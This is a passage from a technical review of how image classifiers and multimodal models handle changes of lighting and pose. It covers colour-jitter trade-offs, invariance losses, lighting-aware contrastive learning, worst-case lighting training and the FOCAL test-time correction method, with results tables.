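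Relighting several photographs of one object with IC-Light wouldn't fill this gap. *3DPR* generated new views of faces, relit each view separately, and found that the light was inconsistent across views. In a factorial design, the light would then differ slightly from pose to pose, and this difference would distort the measured interaction between pose and lighting. Renderers and real lamps avoid this problem because they can keep the light the same across poses.

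### Multimodal models of 2026

No published study appears to test any of the three attacks on a multimodal model released in 2026. MSLA is from 2026, but it targets versions of CLIP and older captioning models. More recent lighting tests on new models measure related abilities.

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) asked people and 12 open-weight models which of two rendered objects had the same material as a third, where guessing gives 50%. Either the light or the object's shape differed. When the light changed, Qwen3.8-27B, the best model at this task, was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape changed, the model scored 74.1% and people 83.1%. At least one recent model therefore matches materials under ordinary changes of light about as well as people do. This may not carry over to relighting attacks on object recognition, because the lights were six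 natural panoramas not chosen to cause errors, and the task was matching materials rather than naming objects.

*Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of coloured charts in which one chart had a colour cast. All three named the cast correctly in all 24 pairs. Their estimates of the light's colour temperature were off by 715 to 1,056 kelvin on average, compared with 1,358 to 2,133 for five open models. When the light on a single patch changed, each of the three gave the patch the same colour name in 80% to 85% of cases, but the name was often wrong even in daylight. A model that detects a red cast could in principle allow for it when naming an object, but tests on charts can't show whether it does.

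Darkness remains a problem for at least some open models. In *SynDORBench* (2026), no model reached an F1-score of 0.8 in night scenes, though many reached that level comfortably by day. The F1-score accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. A dark picture may lack the information a model needs, so a low score at night is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than an error on a well-lit picture that people can read.

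## Training and test-time correction for light, pose or both

Engineers can help a classifier handle unusual light by changing its training or by correcting each image before classification, and both approaches also exist for pose. VIAT and Omniview-Tuning trained networks on many views, and Liu, Tao and colleagues trained one on adversarial light, but those results don't show whether improving robustness to one factor helps or harms robustness to the other. The best evidence that it can cause harm comes from colour jitter, the easiest and most common remedy for lighting.

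### What colour jitter does to pose

Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of training photographs but keeps their labels, so the network learns not to depend on those properties. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-X* that it makes a network more robust to changes in colour and brightness but less robust to changes in pose.

To record how each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs differs from a typical one, trained annotators compared it with three prototypes, the pictures of the same category that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked any of 16 factors that differed, such as pose, background, colour, "darker" and "brighter", and described the difference in words. A language model then selected the ticked factor closest to the description as the photograph's main difference.

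For each factor, the team computed an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with that main difference / error rate on all photographs.

If a network misclassifies 25% of all photographs and 35% of the darker ones, its ratio for "darker" is 1.4. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference to the error rate.

The team trained ResNet-50 many times, changing only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation. As colour jitter grew stronger, the ratios for "colour" and "darker" fell and the ratio for pose rose. Judging by the axes of the published plots, the pose ratio ranged from about 0.78 to 0.82 and the ratio for darker pictures from about 1.2 to 1.6.

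The effect on pose is therefore small, but it applies to far more photographs. The last column below assumes an overall error rate of 25%.

| Main difference | Photographs | Standard error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 15,031 | 0.01 |
| Colour | 6,138 | 0.02 |
| Darker | 123 | 0.16 |
| Brighter | 45 | 0.26 |

At that error rate, a rise of 0.04 in the pose ratio means about 150 more errors, while a fall of 0.4 in the ratio for darker pictures means only 12 fewer. The trade could be a bad one on ImageNet's mix of photographs. For a camera that works mostly at night, the gain on darker pictures would outweigh the loss on pose.

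The pose ratio can also rise without any new errors on the pose photographs, because its denominator is the overall error rate. If jitter lowers the overall rate from 25% to 24% and leaves the rate on pose photographs at 19.5%, the ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.81. Accuracy on the pose photographs at each jitter strength would show whether the network got worse at them.

It is also unclear which part of the treatment caused the effect. At full strength, the training program turned half of the pictures grey and solarised 30%, which inverts their bright pixels. Neither step resembles a change of lamp. Testing jitter without these two steps would show whether ordinary changes of brightness and hue do the same harm.

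The other augmentations had side effects too. Random cropping, which trains the network on enlarged parts of each picture, improved robustness to pose but made the network worse at recognizing atypical breeds and subtypes. Blurring improved robustness to unusual textures but reduced robustness to pose. In a wider comparison of existing models, Idrissi and colleagues found that models trained on larger datasets tended to be more accurate across the factors, while training methods designed for robustness brought no significant improvement.

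### What labels on found photographs leave open

The jitter experiment is good evidence that the augmentation changed the ratios, since only the seed and the augmentation strength varied. The labels are much weaker evidence that pose or darkness itself causes the errors.

Annotators ticked the pose label whenever the object's pose or position in the frame differed from the prototypes. They ticked it for about 80% of the photographs, so a labelled pose is not necessarily unusual. When pose is the main difference, the object's colour, texture and surroundings are probably close to typical, which makes the picture easy to classify. This would explain why the pose ratio is below 1 even though ViewFool and *Strike (with) a Pose* found severe failures on unusual views.

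Darker photographs may also be hard for reasons other than darkness. They may show night scenes, in which the camera adds noise and blur, or belong to difficult categories. Each photograph has only one annotator. Above all, the collection doesn't show any object under more than one light, so nobody can check whether a network that fails on a dark photograph would have succeeded on a bright one of the same object.

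The labels are also poorly suited to measuring the interaction between light and pose. Annotators marked 515 photographs as darker, whether or not that was the main difference. If 80% of these also have a pose label, only about 100 are left to compare them with, and the two groups may also differ in category and background.

### Unseen combinations of object and light

Researchers who control the photographs can test more precisely whether a network that has learned a lighting condition from some objects can recognize another object under it. In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) trained networks on some combinations of category and orientation, or of category and illumination, and tested them on the held-out combinations.

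Five objects and five lights, for example, make 25 combinations. A network could train on ten of them, with each object under two lights and each light on two objects, and be tested on the other 15. Every object and light in the test would be familiar, but the pairings would be new. This tests whether the network can separate the object from the light, but not whether it can handle a new light, such as a red lamp when it has only trained on white ones.

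For the lighting test, the team used a robot arm to photograph real objects under five lights. The experiments used five of the ten objects in the full collection. The orientation tests used other datasets, including iLab-2M, which contains images of toy vehicles.

The networks did poorly on unseen combinations even when they had many training pictures. Sakai and colleagues tried three changes to the training:

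- Late stopping continues the training long after accuracy on the familiar combinations has levelled off, when most engineers would stop.
- Batch-normalisation tuning adjusts how the network standardises its internal features. During training, the network rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the current batch of pictures, and it keeps a running average of these for later use: new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × batch value. The team tuned β, which sets how slowly the average changes.
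- The invariance loss penalises the network when its internal activity differs between pictures of the same category in different orientations or under different lights. The network then minimises classification loss + λ × difference in activity, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

All three are meant to produce invariant neurons, which respond to an object in the same way whatever its orientation or illumination. Only the invariance loss optimizes for this directly.

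The 2021 version, *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, reports a best gain of 22.2 points on unseen combinations but doesn't name the dataset. It also reports an improvement of about 20% on illumination from the invariance loss. It shows the gains for each dataset in graphs and counts how often each approach came out ahead. The approaches can therefore help with both lighting and orientation, but the published numbers don't show which benefits more.

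Using all three approaches together often gave worse results than ordinary training. Remedies can evidently interact, just as light and pose can.

Sakai and colleagues did not test combinations of orientation and lighting. A network trained with an invariance loss for lighting might lose some of its tolerance for pose, as happens with colour jitter, or gain some. Testing this would require a single set of photographs that varies both factors, and training pairs that differ in lighting alone, in orientation alone or in both.

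### A network that keeps track of the light

Colour jitter and the invariance loss both train a network to ignore lighting, but human vision seems to work differently. A common theory is that the brain estimates the illumination and corrects for it. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy et al., 2026) bases a training method on this theory.

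The method extends contrastive learning, the kind of training that CLIP uses, but it matches pictures with other pictures instead of captions. For a picture q and a match k, the loss is

L = −log [exp(sim(q, k)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, b)/τ)],

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is 0.2, and the sum runs over the pictures b in the comparison. Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.8, and two other pictures have 0.2 and 0. With all three in the sum, the fraction is 54.6/58.3 and the loss is 0.07. If the similarity of the match falls to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.41.

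Zhu and colleagues gave the network two output branches, or heads, with separate definitions of a match. For the content head, two pictures match if a virtual camera took them from nearby positions and angles, even under different lights. For the lighting head, they match if they have the same light, whatever they show. The network minimises

content loss + α × lighting loss,

with α = 1 in the main experiments. Both heads share all the earlier layers, so those layers have to keep information about the objects and about the light. In the standard setup, the lighting head gets one eighth of the final embedding.

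The training pictures show the inside of a virtual house. The camera took ten pictures at each of 102,197 points along a path, one under the default light and nine under other realistic skies, for about a million in all. After training, the team froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features, or an object detector for one test. The accuracies are low because the network learned from a single house and without category labels.

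The next table compares training with and without the lighting head. In the last two rows, simple edits of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma (a brightness curve) replace the rendered lights. Each value is the mean of three runs with its standard error.

| Training lights | Test | Without lighting head | With lighting head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | ImageNet categories | 20.2 ± 0.1 | 21.7 ± 0.4 |
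| Rendered | Objects in dark photographs (ExDark) | 28.7 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.2 |
| Rendered | Type of lighting in ExDark | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 52.8 ± 0.2 |
| Rendered | Object detection (PASCAL VOC) | 48.6 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.2 |
| Edited, virtual house | Smaller ImageNet test | 18.0 ± 0.1 | 18.4 ± 0.2 |
| Edited, ImageNet pictures | Smaller ImageNet test | 20.9 ± 0.3 | 21.4 ± 0.3 |

With rendered lights, the lighting head raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. Both networks in that comparison trained on the same renders with the same random colour changes, so the gain comes on top of plain colour augmentation. With edited lights, the gain was within the noise, perhaps because simple edits can't move a shadow or a highlight.

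The paper also reports lower accuracy with edited lights than with rendered ones, but this comparison is less reliable because the table headings indicate that the edited versions were tested on the smaller ImageNet benchmark, in which the classifier trains on only 50 pictures per category. In one experiment, where Zhu and colleagues trained with category labels on ImageNet pictures, adding the task of naming the lighting edit raised accuracy from 42.3% to 43.5%.

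The most relevant result for robustness to light is on ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light. The full embedding classified objects hardly better than the standard network did. The content part alone scored 29.9%, better than the full embedding, so the explicit lighting features didn't help there. The method seems to produce slightly better general features, but it is still uncertain whether they are robust to changes in lighting, because none of the tests used the same object under two lights.

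The standard network also retained less information about the lighting than the network with a lighting head. The accuracy of a readout of the lighting condition fell by nearly half in the last block of the standard network, and fell less in the other network. As with AlexNet, the readout doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

The team didn't test pose or large changes of viewpoint, but suggested viewpoint as a factor for future work. The content head already matches pictures from neighbouring camera positions under different lights, so it may build some tolerance for both factors at once. Both versions of the network have this head, so testing them on viewpoint changes would show whether the lighting head adds to that tolerance or takes up capacity needed for it. When the team gave the lighting head half of the embedding, ImageNet accuracy fell to 19.4%, below that of the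 standard network.

### An early attempt to train for the worst light

An older method, from 2020, trained a network against the worst-case lighting instead of a variety of lights. Its task was material segmentation, which means labeling each part of a picture as wood, metal, fabric and so on, rather than classifying the whole image.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, started from photographs of about a thousand indoor scenes, each under 25 lights. They trained a generator g that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z and returns the same scene under another light. The permitted lights for a picture are then

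{g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where a larger ε allows a wider range. A search over z finds the light that does the most harm, which the team used for adversarial training. The generator removes the need for a 3D model or a formula for the lamps.

The table gives segmentation accuracy under ordinary changes of light and under the worst light in the widest range tested.

| Training pictures | Ordinary lighting changes | Worst light |
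|---|---|---|
| One fixed light direction | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| All the photographed lights | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random lights from the generator | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst lights from the generator | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes by 3.5 points. About 60% of the total improvement over a fixed light came simply from training on varied real photographs. Variety alone also produced much of the gain from VIAT and from adversarial light on oranges.

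The 35.4% probably makes the method look better than it is, since the same generator produced the worst-case lighting for both training and testing. A network may learn patterns specific to the generator as well as how light behaves. Wong and Kolter didn't test a new camera position.

### Choosing a more typical version of the picture

Test-time correction doesn't change the classifier's weights, so it can't weaken the classifier's tolerance for another factor the way retraining can. FOCAL, the method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025), generates many candidate versions of an image, ranks them by how typical they look, and passes the top-ranked one to the classifier.

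The ranking uses foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of data. One score comes from CLIP's similarity between the candidate and each possible label:

CLIP score = mean similarity − 0.5 × highest similarity.

Lower scores are better. A candidate with a mean of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.30 scores 0, while one with a mean of 0.12 and a maximum of 0.34 scores −0.05. Pictures that fit one label well and the rest poorly therefore tend to score better. For some tasks, including viewpoint, FOCAL adds a score from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. FOCAL adds noise to the candidate and measures how accurately Stable Diffusion predicts that noise. The predictions should be most accurate for typical pictures.

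Lens, the method that picks among camera settings, can favour a picture that fits a wrong label well, and the CLIP score may have the same weakness.

#### Viewpoint

To correct a viewpoint, FOCAL may need to show sides of the object that are not in the picture. It uses TRELLIS, a generative model that builds a textured 3D object from one image, with guesses for the hidden sides, and then renders 60 views of that object.

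Singhal and colleagues tested this on 14,789 rendered objects and ranked 36 views of each by how well the classifier, a version of CLIP adapted to pictures without backgrounds, recognised the object. On the hardest views, accuracy rose from 12.0% to about 62%. A comparison with randomly chosen TRELLIS views shows where that gain came from:

| Original view | Random generated view | FOCAL's first choice | Average over FOCAL's top ten |
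|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 75.3% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Hardest | 56.2% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Mean | 67.8% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

For the hardest views, almost any generated view was better than the original, so the ranking added only about 5 points. The ranking helped mainly on easy views, where a randomly chosen view was often worse than the one FOCAL chose. Averaging the classifier's scores over ten high-ranking views helped more with the hardest cases than using one.

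The team also selected frames from CO3D's object videos where the classifier gave the correct label a low probability. They kept only clear frames with a good outline of the object, which left 1,504 in the stricter test and 1,865 in the other.

| Version of the frame | Correct label below 30% probability | Correct label below 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Rotated at random in the image plane | 38.8% | 46.6% |
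| One fixed view from TRELLIS | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| FOCAL | 49.5% | 55.3% |

In the stricter test, randomly rotating the flat picture produced three quarters of FOCAL's gain, without any new view of the object. This is probably because the team chose frames on which the classifier did badly, so many different changes could make a correct answer more likely. The 44-point gain is real for those frames but is weak evidence of the gain on an average frame. On the rendered objects, the correction somewhat reduced accuracy when the original view was already good.

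#### Colour and contrast

The colour test multiplied the red, green and blue channels of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images by different amounts, and FOCAL searched for multipliers that made each image look typical. This raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average and by nearly 15 on the largest colour shifts. The contrast test raised each pixel value to a power γ between about 0.14 and 7.4. FOCAL's correction raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average and by nearly 12 on the strongest changes.

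These color changes are easier to undo than many changes of lamp. The ratio of red to green varied between about 0.37 and 2.7 times its original value, so every channel kept some signal and a second multiplication could restore the original colors. This would not be possible under a pure red lamp. The test also left shadows and highlights in place, so it is closer to a white-balance error than to moving a lamp.

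The most typical colours are not always the correct ones. When Singhal and colleagues used FOCAL to estimate the colour of the light, its median error, measured as an angle between colours, was 6.4°, compared with 1.3° for a specialised method. Classification may not require perfect colours, but correcting towards typical colours could make an unusually coloured object harder to classify.

In a further test with real relighting software, CLIP scored the day version of a street scene higher than the night version in 91% of 2,000 pairs. The team measured only these scores, not whether a classifier recognised more objects after relighting.

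#### What the correction costs

FOCAL can lower accuracy on pictures that needed no correction. The effect is clearest for camera roll, which tilts the whole picture. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for upright pictures and for pictures turned by random multiples of 45°. FOCAL raises overall accuracy only when the share of randomly turned pictures exceeds the value in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

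| Classifier | Upright | Upright, FOCAL | Turned | Turned, FOCAL | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 40% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 35% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 22% |

Applying FOCAL to every picture would usually lower accuracy, because most photo collections contain far too few tilted pictures. A detector that first decides whether a picture needs correcting would help. In a preliminary test, such a detector distinguished upright pictures from tilted ones 95% of the time.

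Computing time is another obstacle. The times below are per image, without optimisation, and the viewpoint test ran on a newer graphics card than the others.

| Correction | Candidates | Time | Computation compared with one classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the image plane | 8 | 0.5 s | 8 times |
| Contrast | 12 | 1.2 s | 12 times |
| Colour | 35 | 5.2 s | 35 times |
| Viewpoint | 61 | 13.3 s | not reported |

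Building the 3D object took 45% of the time for viewpoint. A plain grid search evaluates each candidate independently, so several processors could share the work, though the total computation would be the same.

#### Odd light and an odd view together

Singhal and colleagues corrected viewpoint, colour and contrast in separate experiments, and the user must specify in advance which kind of correction an image needs. Correcting the colour in a picture of a mug seen from below does not change the viewpoint, so a gain in robustness to lighting does not carry over to pose.

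Combining every view with every colour would give 61 × 35 = 2,135 candidates, which would take more than five minutes per picture to rank at the speed of the colour test. A guided search needs fewer candidates, but the team's search over six camera settings in a virtual scene still used 500 and took about four minutes.

The order of the corrections could matter too. TRELLIS may build a worse 3D object from a strongly tinted or dark picture, which favours correcting the colour first. But the CLIP score may be unreliable for colour when CLIP can't recognise the object from that side, which favours correcting the view first. Because TRELLIS infers the object's surface from a single photograph, it may also include the original shadows in the surface texture, and the shadows would then rotate with the object. A test would need images of the same objects with only the light changed, only the view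 changed, and both changed. It would compare the two orders and a joint search on each set.
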